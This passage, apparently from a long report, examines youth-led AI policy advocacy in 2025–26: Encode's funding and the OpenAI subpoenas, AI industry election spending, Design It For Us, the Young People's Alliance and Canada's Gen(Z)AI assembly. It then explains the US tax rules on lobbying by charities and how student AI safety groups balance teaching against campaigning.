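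The Decoder reported that OpenAI sent a similar subpoena to The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had no part in Musk's lawsuit. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned against the same restructuring, and that this raised the same questions about funding. By that reasoning, any group that publicly agreed with Musk on one issue could face a subpoena.

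OpenAI therefore asked for considerably more than its explanation required, but that doesn't prove it meant to frighten anyone, because lawyers in ordinary commercial disputes also ask for too much. OpenAI didn't pursue the documents, which could mean that the request was routine and not worth a court fight, or that it had served its purpose once it was delivered. OpenAI's instructions to its law firm would be much better evidence, but they are not public. If OpenAI did mean to intimidate Encode, it didn't work for long, since Encode kept lobbying for SB 53 and told the story two months later.

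### Is Encode a front for its donors?

Neither Kwon nor anyone else has produced evidence that Musk funded Encode. A broader accusation is that other wealthy donors decide what youth groups say. Good evidence of control would be a donor's right to choose Encode's leaders, a grant conditional on support for a particular bill, or a sudden change of position just after a large gift. Shared opinions aren't enough, because foundations look for groups that already agree with them.

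The published grant records show nothing of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's money was for general support, so Encode could decide how to spend it. The two organisations had also publicly agreed on strict licensing by October 2023, before the year the institute lists for the grant. But a general grant can give a donor influence if the recipient needs it renewed, and $250,000 was a lot for an organisation with three employees.

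Encode's funders and priorities changed in the same direction. Its early funding included a prize for work on race relations, and its later donors include two best known for concern about catastrophic risk. Revanur attributes her change of mind to using ChatGPT. Her account and the funding record are consistent with donors choosing a group whose views had moved towards theirs. Donors can still shape youth advocacy by choosing which groups to fund, because the groups they fund can hire lawyers while groups with other priorities remain volunteer networks.

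Tallinn's position is more awkward for Encode than anything known about Musk. Besides funding grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. So Kwon's question about commercial interests was reasonable, even though OpenAI's subpoena focused on Musk. There is no sign that Tallinn asked Encode for anything in return, and SB 53 also applies to Anthropic.

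Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. Encode's *Donate* adds that ordinary employees at all of those AI companies have given money because they want regulation. The rule doesn't exclude investors, and an ordinary engineer at a leading AI company may own shares worth millions. Encode, which campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, could answer most of these doubts just by publishing its annual income and the size of every large gift.

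### Revanur's conciliatory statement

After Calvin's thread, Revanur published a statement that was noticeably kinder to OpenAI. She called the company's concerns about collusion reasonable, said it wanted to be a force for good, described its success as "critical to American dominance" and wrote that people criticised it disproportionately. Qureshi told her in 2026 that the statement read like an attempt to appease OpenAI, and asked why she hadn't pressed harder.

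Revanur replied that she had also said in her statement that OpenAI's conduct was well below the standard it should meet. She wanted the public to know about the subpoenas without making future cooperation impossible, since Encode would keep meeting OpenAI's lobbyists in Sacramento, Springfield, Albany and Washington. She said relations had "improved quite a bit" by 2026, and many OpenAI employees had supported Encode. She thought OpenAI's backing for the Illinois audit law had partly vindicated her.

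It is weak support for her approach, since she doesn't claim much credit for OpenAI's change of position. Her concern for access also creates a risk unrelated to donors, because an organisation that needs a company's cooperation on every bill may criticise it less. Revanur still criticised OpenAI in the same interview, though, calling its political activities "pretty shady".

### The industry's election money

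She was referring partly to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to NOTUS (2026).

The committee said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. But Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that election filings showed $50.8 million for the super PAC and affiliated groups. Money held by the nonprofits may explain part of the difference. By April 2026 the network claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

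Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is at least 600 times the $90,000 in Encode's federal lobbying reports. The first figure covers election spending and the second covers lobbying, but Encode has no comparable sum to spend on either.

Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported, with two races still uncalled. Many of them ran in safe seats, so the success rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts crypto and AI committees together and reports that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election.

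*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the most expensive failure. Two committees connected with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Democrats did well across the country, so Graham might have lost whatever the AI industry did.

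Leading the Future had its best-known success in a Democratic primary in New York in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's authors. Groups in favour of stricter rules spent $19 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. The industry had kept one opponent out of Congress but hadn't gained a friendlier candidate. Its spending may also have discouraged other politicians from supporting regulation, but election results can't show that.

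The campaign for regulation was also well funded. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, says it spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Encode's side therefore has more money than Encode's small budget suggests, and some of it also comes from an AI company with commercial interests. Leading the Future plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

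## Which other youth groups campaign on AI, and whom do they represent?

Two other American groups, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance, campaign for AI laws in young people's name. Design It For Us began with child safety online and has moved towards frontier AI, while the Young People's Alliance treats AI mainly as a threat to jobs and friendships. In Canada, researchers instead chose 100 young people by lottery and had them write recommendations together.

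### Design It For Us

Design It For Us started as a 2022 campaign for California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. A design code regulates how companies build their products, such as what an app does by default with a child's data, rather than which posts they must delete. Two activist groups, Tech(nically) Politics and the Log Off Movement, formed the campaign, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *'Design It for Us' tour visits UNC, discusses social media use* (2024). Design It For Us says the coalition itself began in March 2023. Two co-chairs and a team of organising directors, all aged 18 to 26, lead it. One co-chair in 2024 was Zamaan Qureshi, who is not the Qureshi who interviewed Revanur.

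The coalition Design It For Us claims in *We're demanding a better online world for everyone* that it has 330 members in 37 states, 18 member organisations and a wider network of more than 12,000 young people. It mobilises for a bill when a supermajority of the coalition supports the bill. That rule should stop the co-chairs from committing everyone to a bill on their own, though the group doesn't explain whether individuals or organisations vote.

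Some of these groups share members, so adding up their membership figures could count the same person more than once. One high-school student was a teen advocate for Common Sense Media, helped run the Log Off Movement's chapters and belonged to Design It For Us. She wrote Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, an article against a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

The methods of Design It For Us are more public than Encode's negotiations over the text of bills. In a fundraising email at the end of 2025, the group described protests against Apple and Meta, a training academy for state organisers, and its own investigation of Instagram's accounts for teenagers, which it said were failing their users. Design It For Us became an independent organisation that year.

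The group published seven principles on AI in May 2024. According to The Up and Up, it wants companies to take responsibility for safety, report openly on their systems and deal with the problems in their business model. It wants schools to have access to AI under strict rules, and it doesn't want AI to replace human skills. It also supports suitable uses of AI and asks for "a meaningful seat at the table" for young people. The group's leaders were particularly worried about that year's election, in which they expected AI-generated news articles and subtly altered videos of candidates.

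None of the seven principles is specifically about catastrophic risk. Qureshi called the platform "complementary" to Encode's *AI 2030*, which his group, Design It For Us, had signed. In a December 2025 email, the group also counted SB 53 among the laws its supporters had helped to pass. The email cites the group's own endorsement as evidence for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on sexual images made without consent, but only a Politico article for SB 53. Design It For Us wasn't a sponsor of SB 53 and probably played only a small part in its passage.

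### The Young People's Alliance

Two high-school students in North Carolina, Sam Hiner and Mick Tobin, founded the Young People's Alliance because they thought young people had too little political power. By November 2025 it had a team on Capitol Hill and chapters on 26 campuses, according to The Hilltop's *Howard Opens a Young People’s Alliance Chapter* (2025). Its *YPA Membership Form* describes the group as a bipartisan movement "completely led by and for young people". Members can phone voters, write policy briefs and meet politicians.

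According to the form, AI could worsen three problems: shrinking economic opportunity, high living costs and a loss of community. On its page of links, the Young People's Alliance promotes a framework for "human-like AI", a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the companion chatbot Replika, and a push by youth and family groups for restrictions on chatbots. The page also has an article on housing policy in North Carolina. The alliance also opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws.

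A new chapter may spend little time on any of this. Safiatou Doukoure, a founder of the Howard University chapter, told The Hilltop that it would deal only with Howard's issues at first. She had trouble finding applicants because students became shy when she mentioned a political organisation, and some feared that she would attack their beliefs. Another member, Lauren Hatten, thought that Black students in particular had too much at stake to stay out of issues like AI and affordability. So the number of chapters is weak evidence that students on those 26 campuses share the alliance's position on chatbots.

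### What the two groups did in Vermont

Both groups testified on a Vermont design code that Governor Phil Scott signed into law on June 12, 2025. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) lists Qureshi as the first outside witness before the Senate committee. Ava Smithing of the Young People's Alliance testified three days later, and Kaitlynn Cherry of Design It For Us spoke to a House committee in April. The law bans abusive data and design practices and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EPIC (2025).

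Design It For Us says it led the law's passage, but the official record suggests a smaller role. Apart from the sponsor and the legislature's lawyer, 23 people testified to the Senate committee, and only two of them came from youth groups. The others included paediatricians, trade associations and the attorney general. Fifteen of Vermont's 30 senators sponsored the bill, so it already had wide support in the chamber.

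Adult-led groups had also worked on the design code for longer. Issue One, a political reform organisation, had supported it since January 2024 and brought a former US House majority leader to testify. The legislature passed the bill that year, but Governor Scott vetoed it and the Senate failed to override him. Legislators were therefore already willing to pass a design code before the youth groups testified in 2025. Scott did change his position, but nobody has shown that young campaigners persuaded him.

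### Child safety and catastrophic risk on one platform

On October 21, 2026, Gold reported in Semafor on the platform of a youth-led AI safety group. Its top goals are:

- preventing catastrophic risk;
- allowing states to pass their own laws;
- protecting people against digital fakes;
- focusing on product design that helps and protects people.

Keeping state laws connects the other goals, just as it united the coalition against preemption. But child safety and catastrophic risk need different bills, and a small group with one legislative expert has to decide which of them that person works on.

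The groups' records show different choices:

| | Present harms | Frontier models and catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design It For Us | Design codes, sexual deepfakes, AI in schools | Signed *AI 2030*; counts SB 53 among its successes |
| Young People's Alliance | Companion chatbots, jobs, loss of community | Opposed the moratorium on state laws; discussed AI risk on a podcast |
| Platform of October 2026 | Digital fakes, protective design | Prevention of catastrophic risk is a top goal |
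| Canada's Gen(Z)AI assembly | Chatbots, misinformation, privacy, age checks | No recommendation specifically on catastrophic risk |

### Canada's assembly of young people

Researchers at McGill University and Simon Fraser University ran a citizens' assembly on AI for young Canadians over seven months in 2025 and 2026. Unlike campaigners, who start with a position and look for people who share it, organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lot, give them time and information, and ask them what the government should do.

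Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues (2026), in *Gen(Z)AI*, explain that they recruited nationally and then used a lottery to select 100 people aged 17 to 23 who would reflect Canada's regions, languages and population. The participants met in four cities, each with its own subject: chatbots in Toronto, the reliability of information in Montreal, privacy in Vancouver and age checks in Halifax. Each forum took three days:

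1. Participants received a briefing pack that took no side. On the first day, they listened to short online talks by experts and asked them questions.
2. Over two days in person, they worked in groups of about five to seven, each with a trained facilitator. They mapped the values and problems that mattered to them, and where these conflicted.
3. The small groups drafted one or two recommendations for each problem. Everyone then walked around a display of the drafts and voted on them.
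4. The whole forum revised a combined list. A recommendation needed the support of at least 90% of participants.

The organisers then posted the results on Make.org, a website where other young Canadians could rank, endorse or amend them.

Each forum had between 23 and 27 members, so three people could block a proposal. The assembly still agreed on 17 recommendations. Some are specific, such as letting chatbot users choose how conversational the system is and giving people copyright in their own features and likeness. Others, such as a call for "privacy-by-default standards for all AI systems", leave the difficult decisions to somebody else. A high threshold probably encourages general wording, because people who would disagree about the details can all vote for the principle.

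Members of the Halifax forum warned that age checks threaten privacy and could drive excluded teenagers to more dangerous sites, but as a compromise they recommended a standard age-verification system for generative AI, based on anonymous digital tokens. That same spring, 31 European youth organisations and activists rejected age gates and bans for social media in *Youth organisations demand social media change, not bans* (2026), a statement published by the digital-rights network EDRi. A campaign group that had signed that statement would have had little reason to help design an age check, even an anonymous one.

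The organisers chose the four subjects. Hayes and colleagues argue that frontier models and catastrophic risk have dominated debates on AI safety and drawn policymakers towards "speculative futures". The organisers didn't ask participants about catastrophic risk, so the 17 recommendations can't show how much it worries young Canadians. The choice of speakers may also have influenced the recommendations. None of the four experts at the chatbot forum represented a chatbot company, and one of them, Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, had also testified on Vermont's design code.

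When the assembly reported in April 2026, Canada had no binding law on AI systems or online platforms. Two bills that would have changed this had died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. Hayes and colleagues addressed the recommendations to the people drafting new bills on online harms and privacy.

There is no sign yet that the government has adopted any of the assembly's recommendations. *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations for AI and Online Harms Governance in Canada* (2026), the announcement of the final report by McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, mentions no commitment from a minister or a party. The organisers had started the project on their own initiative, with money from foundations and a research organisation, so the government did not have to respond formally. An assembly is also less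 able than a lobbying group to follow up on its proposals. Most of the 100 Canadians had gone back to their jobs and courses, while Encode could keep returning to Sacramento as legislators rewrote SB 53.

### What entitles a group to speak for young people?

A group might claim the right to represent young people because they chose the group, because its members resemble them, or because young people have a special stake in the result.

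Young people did not elect any of these leaders. A supermajority of Design It For Us's 330 members can authorise a campaign on behalf of the coalition, but not on behalf of tens of millions of young Americans. Students outside the group who dislike its position on chatbots can't vote its leaders out, and members may not be able to either.

The Canadian assembly has the strongest case for resembling the young people it represents, but 100 people is a small sample. Even if participants had been chosen at random, anywhere from 40% to 60% of them could have held a view that half of young Canadians hold. In a single forum of 25 people, the range would be about 30% to 70%. Participants also had to be willing to spend three days on AI policy, and most 19-year-olds probably aren't.

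The participants then became less typical of young people by learning about the subject from experts. Assemblies are meant to do this, and it makes the recommendations better informed, but they may differ from what most young people think today. Hayes and Linley-Mota call the recommendations "the democratic voice of those who have the most to gain or lose". That is too strong, because about 25 people at a time approved the proposals and the organisers had picked the subjects.

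A youth group can argue that young people have more at stake in AI policy without having been elected by them or having surveyed a representative sample. A 20-year-old may live with the effects of today's AI laws for 60 years, and a 65-year-old senator for perhaps 20. The argument is strongest for lasting harms. For instance, several participants in Vancouver doubted that an AI system could ever "forget" data about them once a company had used it for training. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe next year, which would kill people of all ages, though the young would lose more years of life.

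However, having a stake only gives legislators a reason to listen. Two 20-year-olds with equally long futures can still disagree about whether to license frontier models. Ten-year-olds have an even longer future, but none sit on these groups' boards, so people in their early twenties speak for them much as older adults do.

Political opponents also question whom these groups represent. AFA Action, a conservative Christian organisation, asked in its op-ed *The Young People's Alliance* (2025) whether the alliance was a "Wealthy Progressive Tool". InfluenceWatch calls the parent organisations of Design It For Us left-of-centre. Both critics are partisan, but the question is fair, since many young people are conservative. The alliance's joint work with family groups is some evidence that it reaches beyond the left, though a breakdown of its members by party would be better evidence.

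### Do young people want what the groups demand?

Polls could show whether these groups represent young people's views, but the figures that campaigners cite are mostly about how teenagers use AI. *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for advice or emotional support, which it estimates is about 3 million people. This helps to explain why the Young People's Alliance campaigns on companion chatbots. It doesn't show that those teenagers want restrictions, and some of them may value support that the restrictions would remove.

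A survey by Common Sense Media dealt more directly with policy. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, reports that American parents said by 52% to 32% that using AI in the classroom was wrong, while children under 18 said by a similar margin that it should be encouraged. Reed, who writes on the organisation's behalf, doesn't give the exact question, and parents and pupils may have pictured different uses, such as tutoring or essay writing. Still, an adult guessing what pupils wanted on this subject would probably have been wrong. Design It For Us came closer to pupils' views in 2024, when it asked for access to AI in schools along with strict restrictions.

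Design It For Us has also commissioned a poll, which the think tank Data for Progress carried out with the group on May 15 and 16, 2024. It surveyed likely voters of all ages. According to The Up and Up, 86% agreed that AI companies should "clearly and publicly outline how their tools are created", among other things. 67% supported safety checks and third-party testing for tools like Snapchat's chatbot before people use them. Neither question, as quoted, included a drawback such as a higher price or a delay, which makes it easy to agree. The results for all voters also can't show what young voters in particular think.

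Fischer and colleagues drew on interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers and AI developers. Most of the young people said that bans alone wouldn't work, since many teenagers would get around age checks and might end up using worse tools. Participants in the Halifax forum shared the fear about worse tools. Many of the young people Fischer and colleagues heard from also thought that the notice a New York bill would require, telling users they are talking to an AI, was easy to ignore. They preferred a chatbot that nudged them towards other people or offline activities.

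None of this evidence covers catastrophic risk, preemption or audits of frontier developers. The October platform may well be popular with young people, but these polls can't confirm it. A useful survey would ask a random sample of people aged 16 to 24 to rank deepfakes, job losses and catastrophic risk, and ask whether they would accept a six-month wait for new models in exchange for independent testing.

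### Are young activists there for show?

Participants in the Canadian assembly thought most attempts to involve young people in policy were tokenistic. They told Hayes and colleagues that policymakers often use children's vulnerability to justify a rule, but ask young people for comments only after making the main decisions, which lets officials be photographed with them without having to change anything.

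The date of an invitation may be a better indication of young people's influence than the number of them on a panel. Qureshi testified in Vermont nine days before the Senate committee voted, which was early enough to influence amendments but after the bill had been written. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, which gave it an earlier and better opportunity to shape that bill's text.

The European groups complained that they had even less access. They wrote in a statement, also printed in The Brussels Times, that technology companies spend over €113 million a year lobbying the EU, while policymakers partly or fully exclude young people and their representatives.

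The groups respond by asking for more influence. Design It For Us argues that growing up with these products is a form of expertise. Fischer and colleagues, one of whom was in high school, want young people to help set the agenda, draft the policy and evaluate it afterwards, with appropriate pay and safeguards. They acknowledge that young people may lack some necessary technical and mental health knowledge. They also suggest that policymakers work with existing youth coalitions, including Design It For Us and one that Harrison founded. This would be convenient for officials but would again favour people who had already joined a campaign.

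Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she can't claim to be the voice of the people, and she now prefers the groups affected by AI to speak for themselves. A mother whose child died after using a chatbot can testify about her own family without representing anyone else. But somebody still has to decide which parents, singers or students to call before a hearing, and Encode, which coordinates hundreds of allies, can influence that choice.

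## Can one group both teach students and campaign?

US tax law lets a charity both teach and campaign, as long as lobbying stays a limited part of its work and it never takes sides in an election. A student group that spends a few thousand dollars a year, mostly on food, is unlikely to come near the lobbying limits. Whether a group that campaigns can still teach well is less clear, because students may wonder if they are hearing the best arguments on each side or only those that support the group's current bill.

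### What counts as education

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Education is one of the qualifying purposes. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explained in *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986) when arguing for a position counts as education. An organisation may promote even an unpopular view if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for people to form their own opinion.

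The IRS looks at how an organisation argues, not at what it believes. It counts against the organisation if many of its claims lack support, if it distorts facts, if it relies on inflammatory language and strong feelings, or if it ignores what its audience already knows. A facilitator would be teaching if she told her cohort that she supports licensing frontier models, gave her evidence, and explained fairly why small developers might struggle with the paperwork. Spending the hour calling opponents corrupt would not count as teaching.

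Cases in between are harder. A federal appeals court held in 1980 that the regulation behind this test was unconstitutionally vague. Three years later, the same court noted that the IRS's criteria made the regulation less vague, but it didn't decide whether the regulation was constitutional.

### What counts as lobbying

According to the IRS, an organisation lobbies if it contacts legislators or their staff, or urges the public to contact them, in order to propose, support or oppose legislation. Advocating a bill's adoption or rejection also counts. Legislation includes ballot measures and bills in Congress, state legislatures and city councils, but not decisions by courts, agencies or the White House. A charity that campaigned against a ballot measure, as Encode did against Proposition 25, would therefore have been lobbying.

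Lobbying can't be a substantial part of a charity's activities. By default, the IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including the time staff and volunteers spend lobbying. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its exemption, and it then owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying costs. Managers who knowingly approved the spending may have to pay another 5%.

Congress created an alternative in 1976, partly because it was unclear how much lobbying was "substantial". Under section 501(h), a charity can file a short form and accept a limit in dollars. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a sliding scale based on what the charity spends on its exempt purposes, including administration and the lobbying itself. A charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million may spend up to $225,000 of it on lobbying, plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million. Grassroots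 lobbying, which means urging the public to act on legislation, can take up at most a quarter of that limit, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

For a charity with $2 million of qualifying expenditure, the limits are:

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All lobbying in a year | $225,000 + 5% of $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Grassroots lobbying, within that total | 25% of $250,000 | $62,500 |
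| Average yearly lobbying above which it loses its exemption | 150% of each limit, over four years | $375,000 in total, or $93,750 on grassroots lobbying |

If this charity spends $240,000 on lobbying, including $90,000 on appeals to the public, its total is within the overall limit of $250,000, but its spending on appeals is $27,500 over the separate limit for them. It owes a tax of a quarter of that excess, or $6,875, which it could have avoided by spending the $27,500 on meetings with legislators instead. The $90,000 reported in Encode's three federal lobbying filings would use 36% of the overall limit, not counting any state lobbying.

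The two tests treat unpaid work differently. The IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990) explains that the spending test doesn't limit lobbying that costs nothing, such as calls by volunteers who claim no expenses. A charity that spends $4,000 a year could use only $800 of it for lobbying, but its members could phone legislators every day. The default test would count those hours against it.

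Many student groups aren't charities themselves. If a fiscal sponsor holds a group's money, any lobbying the group pays for will normally count towards the sponsor's limit, so the organisers need to ask the sponsor first.

### A memo, a consultation response, a call and an endorsement

The table applies the rules to a charity that has chosen the spending test. Its distinctions come mainly from the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025).

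| Activity | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Publishing a balanced memo that recommends repealing San Francisco's ban on AI rent-setting | No. Nonpartisan analysis may reach a conclusion. |
| Adding a request to phone the city's supervisors | Yes, grassroots lobbying |
| Answering a White House request for comments on an AI plan | No. The plan isn't legislation. |
| Phoning a state senator to ask for a vote on SB 53 | Yes, direct lobbying |
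| Writing to a committee to endorse a bill | Yes, direct lobbying |
| Endorsing a candidate | The ban on campaigning applies, whatever the cost |

A published memo can later count as lobbying. If a charity wrote it mainly for use in a lobbying campaign, the IRS can treat as lobbying what the charity spent on it in the six months before the campaign first used it. A charity avoids this by first distributing the memo widely without a call to action. The rule is unlikely to affect students who write for a course and publish on the group's website.

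A consultation response could also count as lobbying if its main purpose were to get officials to push a particular bill through Congress. Georgia Tech's two responses concerned a White House plan and a research strategy, so they wouldn't normally count.

If a charity emails its own members urging them to phone a senator, that counts as direct lobbying. The same email to the general public counts as grassroots lobbying, which has a smaller allowance. Asking members to recruit their friends as callers is also grassroots lobbying. A charity may split the cost of a trip between lobbying and other activities. Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) gives the example of a director who spends three days at an educational conference in Washington and one day lobbying, so a quarter of the travel costs count as lobbying. If a student's $800 trip were divided the same way, the charity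 would record $200 as lobbying.

Under the spending test, a charity can say on its website that it supports SB 53, and explain why, without this counting as grassroots lobbying, as long as it doesn't encourage readers to act. Under the default test, advocating a bill's adoption is lobbying even if the charity makes no such appeal.

Charities may not support or oppose candidates for office at all, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. A charity could thus have backed the RAISE Act but not its author, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. It could still have invited all the candidates to a nonpartisan forum on AI.

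Advocates who want more freedom can form a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). Lobbying may be its "sole or primary activity", according to the IRS, and it can do some campaigning for candidates, but an IRS comparison chart shows that donors can't deduct their gifts. A charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying can't then become a 501(c)(4) organisation, so founders have to choose before that happens.

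### University rules

Universities add their own conditions. At Yale, clubs must follow the same regulations as individual students, so a club's protest gets no more latitude than one person's. Rules on money can be stricter than tax law. For example, the University of Virginia guidelines described in *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995) barred groups from spending student activity funds on lobbying or electioneering, but let funded groups hold ideological positions. The Supreme Court ruled that the university couldn't deny funding to a student magazine because of its religious viewpoint, but left the restriction on lobbying in place.

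Under rules like Virginia's, an AI safety group could use university money for a debate about SB 53 but would need other money for a campaign to pass it. Organisers should check their own university's current rules, because a group that loses its registration can lose its rooms and its place at the club fair.

### Why keep teaching and campaigning apart?

The George Washington group made neutrality a rule. Its founder wrote that the group didn't exist to promote any agenda and should give members the tools to form and argue for their own opinions. Members didn't have to believe in existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. If the group invited a Democratic speaker, it was supposed to invite a Republican soon after.

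A rule like this makes it easier to disagree. In spring 2024, Harvard's AISST publicly supported SB 1047. A student who thought the bill would damage open-weight models could still have argued this in an AISST discussion, but would have known that the hosts had already taken the other side. Nobody has reported that this silenced anyone, but most groups would find it hard to endorse a bill and then, in the same week, look for reasons why it was a mistake.

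A neutral group may also attract more people. A political organisation can put students off, as the Young People's Alliance found at Howard University. The George Washington founder wanted knowledgeable people in both parties, and many students there hope to work in government. A conservative student might not want to list on a CV a group known for fighting the Trump administration over preemption. Professors who would give a guest lecture may also hesitate to speak at a campaign group's event.

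The argument that campaigning limits access to officials is weaker. A civil servant at NIST can more comfortably spend 45 minutes with a class than with a pressure group that wants the agency to change its guidance. But legislators and their staff regularly meet advocates, and Encode took part in negotiations on SB 1047 because it was campaigning for the bill.

A neutral group still has a point of view, because someone decides whether to spend a week on extinction or on deepfakes. The George Washington group also belonged to the Alexander Hamilton Society, whose stated mission includes "strong and principled American leadership" in the world. A group that never endorses a bill can teach students to see AI policy mainly as a contest with China, or mainly as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

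### Teaching or undisclosed recruitment?

The George Washington founder wanted members to be free to disagree with him, but he also wrote that if people who came to learn about AI policy happened to start caring about existential risk, "that is all the better". He had kept the group broad because most people don't accept the more extreme arguments about AI safety, and he wanted to start from the views they already held.

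Teachers often have this kind of hope. An economics lecturer may hope her students will come to favour free trade, and a climate scientist rarely minds if his students become worried about the climate. They are still teaching if they present the evidence honestly and don't mark down students who aren't persuaded. The founder did well by this standard. He let members write about whatever they liked, published the memos he thought missed the main point, and put his slides online where anyone could check them for bias.

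Other facts make the group look more like a recruitment effort. The founder judged it partly by how many people had started working on AI safety who otherwise wouldn't have. Kairos, which provided most of the money, describes its purpose as "accelerating talent into the fields of AI safety and policy". A student who came for pizza and an introduction to AI policy might have wanted to know about the founder's measure and the funder's aim. The founder explained his reasoning publicly after the semester, but it is unclear how much of it he had told members at the start.

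The group could settle most of this by explaining in a few sentences on its sign-up form that the founder believes advanced AI might cause human extinction, that members don't have to agree, that the main funder wants more people to work on AI safety, and that the organisers will count how many members do. It would be hard to call the group's recruitment deceptive if nearly everyone still signed up. If many students stayed away, the organisers would learn that some had been joining only because they didn't know these things.

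Disclosure probably does little harm to a popular group. AISST is open about its concern with catastrophic risk and still has far more applicants than places. A new group at a university with less interest in the subject might be hurt more.

But telling students about a bias doesn't remove it. An organiser can announce his views in the first week and then assign eight weeks of readings that all agree with him. Groups should therefore find the IRS's standard for education useful alongside disclosure, even if it doesn't legally apply to them. At the end of the course, organisers could ask participants for the strongest argument against the organisers' own position. If nobody can give a good one, the course has failed to educate them, even if the sign-up form was honest.

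### Why combine them?

The main argument for combining teaching and campaigning is that time may be short. If the George Washington founder is right that superintelligence may be only two or three years away, a first-year student who spends four years preparing may be ready too late. Even an amateurish campaign this year might then be worth more than training someone who becomes an excellent official in 2036.

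Revanur, who also worries about short timelines, told 80,000 Hours that Encode's philosophy amid such uncertainty is "if you do everything, you will win". She thinks the main value of the California and New York laws is that they give capable states the staff and powers to act quickly if the federal government doesn't. A student who helps pass such a law before graduating adds to that capacity, whatever job they take later.

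But short timelines don't necessarily favour campaigning by student groups. In the discussion under *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organiser at the University of Chicago argued that the students most serious about near-term impact tend to drop out, as three there had done. The organiser argued that those who stay may as well plan for a world in which AI takes more than five years to become dangerous, since that is where a university group has the most influence. The organiser admitted to being biased, because they think very short timelines are unlikely. Still, a student who believes a law must pass this year could volunteer for an organisation that already has lawyers and lobbyists.

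Students also learn things from campaigning that they can't easily get from readings. By trying to get a bill through a committee, they learn that the chair matters more than most of the members, and that an aide may have five minutes for a subject they have studied for months. Gandhi and Billen learned the work as student volunteers before they helped to run Encode. Students can get part of this experience without taking sides, for example by drafting amendments for two opposing clients or answering a consultation, but they wouldn't experience being turned down by a real legislator.

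Campaigners also argue that early laws matter most because other states copy them, as New York and Illinois copied California's. On this view, a group that stays neutral until its members graduate misses the years when legislators are choosing the definitions.

That is true, but a campus group can rarely do much about it. AISST and MIT's MAIA seem only to have endorsed SB 1047. Revanur said industry lobbyists had built relationships with legislators over five, ten or fifteen years, while most student organisers leave within four. She also warned that advocates can make things worse by asking for too much too soon, and thought SB 1047, which experienced professionals had worked on, might have done so to some extent. Students who call a legislator without knowing what their allies have already negotiated could easily do harm.

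The founder of George Washington's group was more optimistic about what a few people can do. He wrote that the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had "narrowly failed" after about a dozen AI safety activists opposed it. But the Senate rejected it almost unanimously, and many larger groups had also opposed it. A few activists may have mattered earlier in the process, but the moratorium's defeat isn't a good example of a dozen people changing the result by themselves.

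### Georgia Tech's plan to expand advocacy

In mid-2025, Georgia Tech's organisers wrote that they had thought too narrowly about what a college club usually does. They planned more advocacy for 2025-26. They expected AI to become a major issue for voters because of privacy, misuse and above all unemployment, and wanted to explain their concerns to politicians and to business and community leaders. They hoped to run workshops developed by BlueDot and the AI Safety Awareness Foundation, but hadn't decided on the details.

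Most of this would be education under the tax rules, since a workshop on what advanced AI might do needn't mention a bill. The group had already taken positions on campus. At a conference held by the university's open-source office, its members argued against publishing the weights of frontier models. Someone later called the talk "provocative", but the organisers thought most of the audience was surprisingly receptive. A good talk on one side of a debate can help educate students, particularly at a conference where most of the other speakers probably take the opposite view.

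It is unclear how much of the plan the group carried out. The university's account from April 2026 describes much the same mix of activities as the year before. The workshops for politicians and business leaders may have happened without the university noticing. The organisers were at least partly right about the voters, though, judging by the exit poll from the 2026 midterms.

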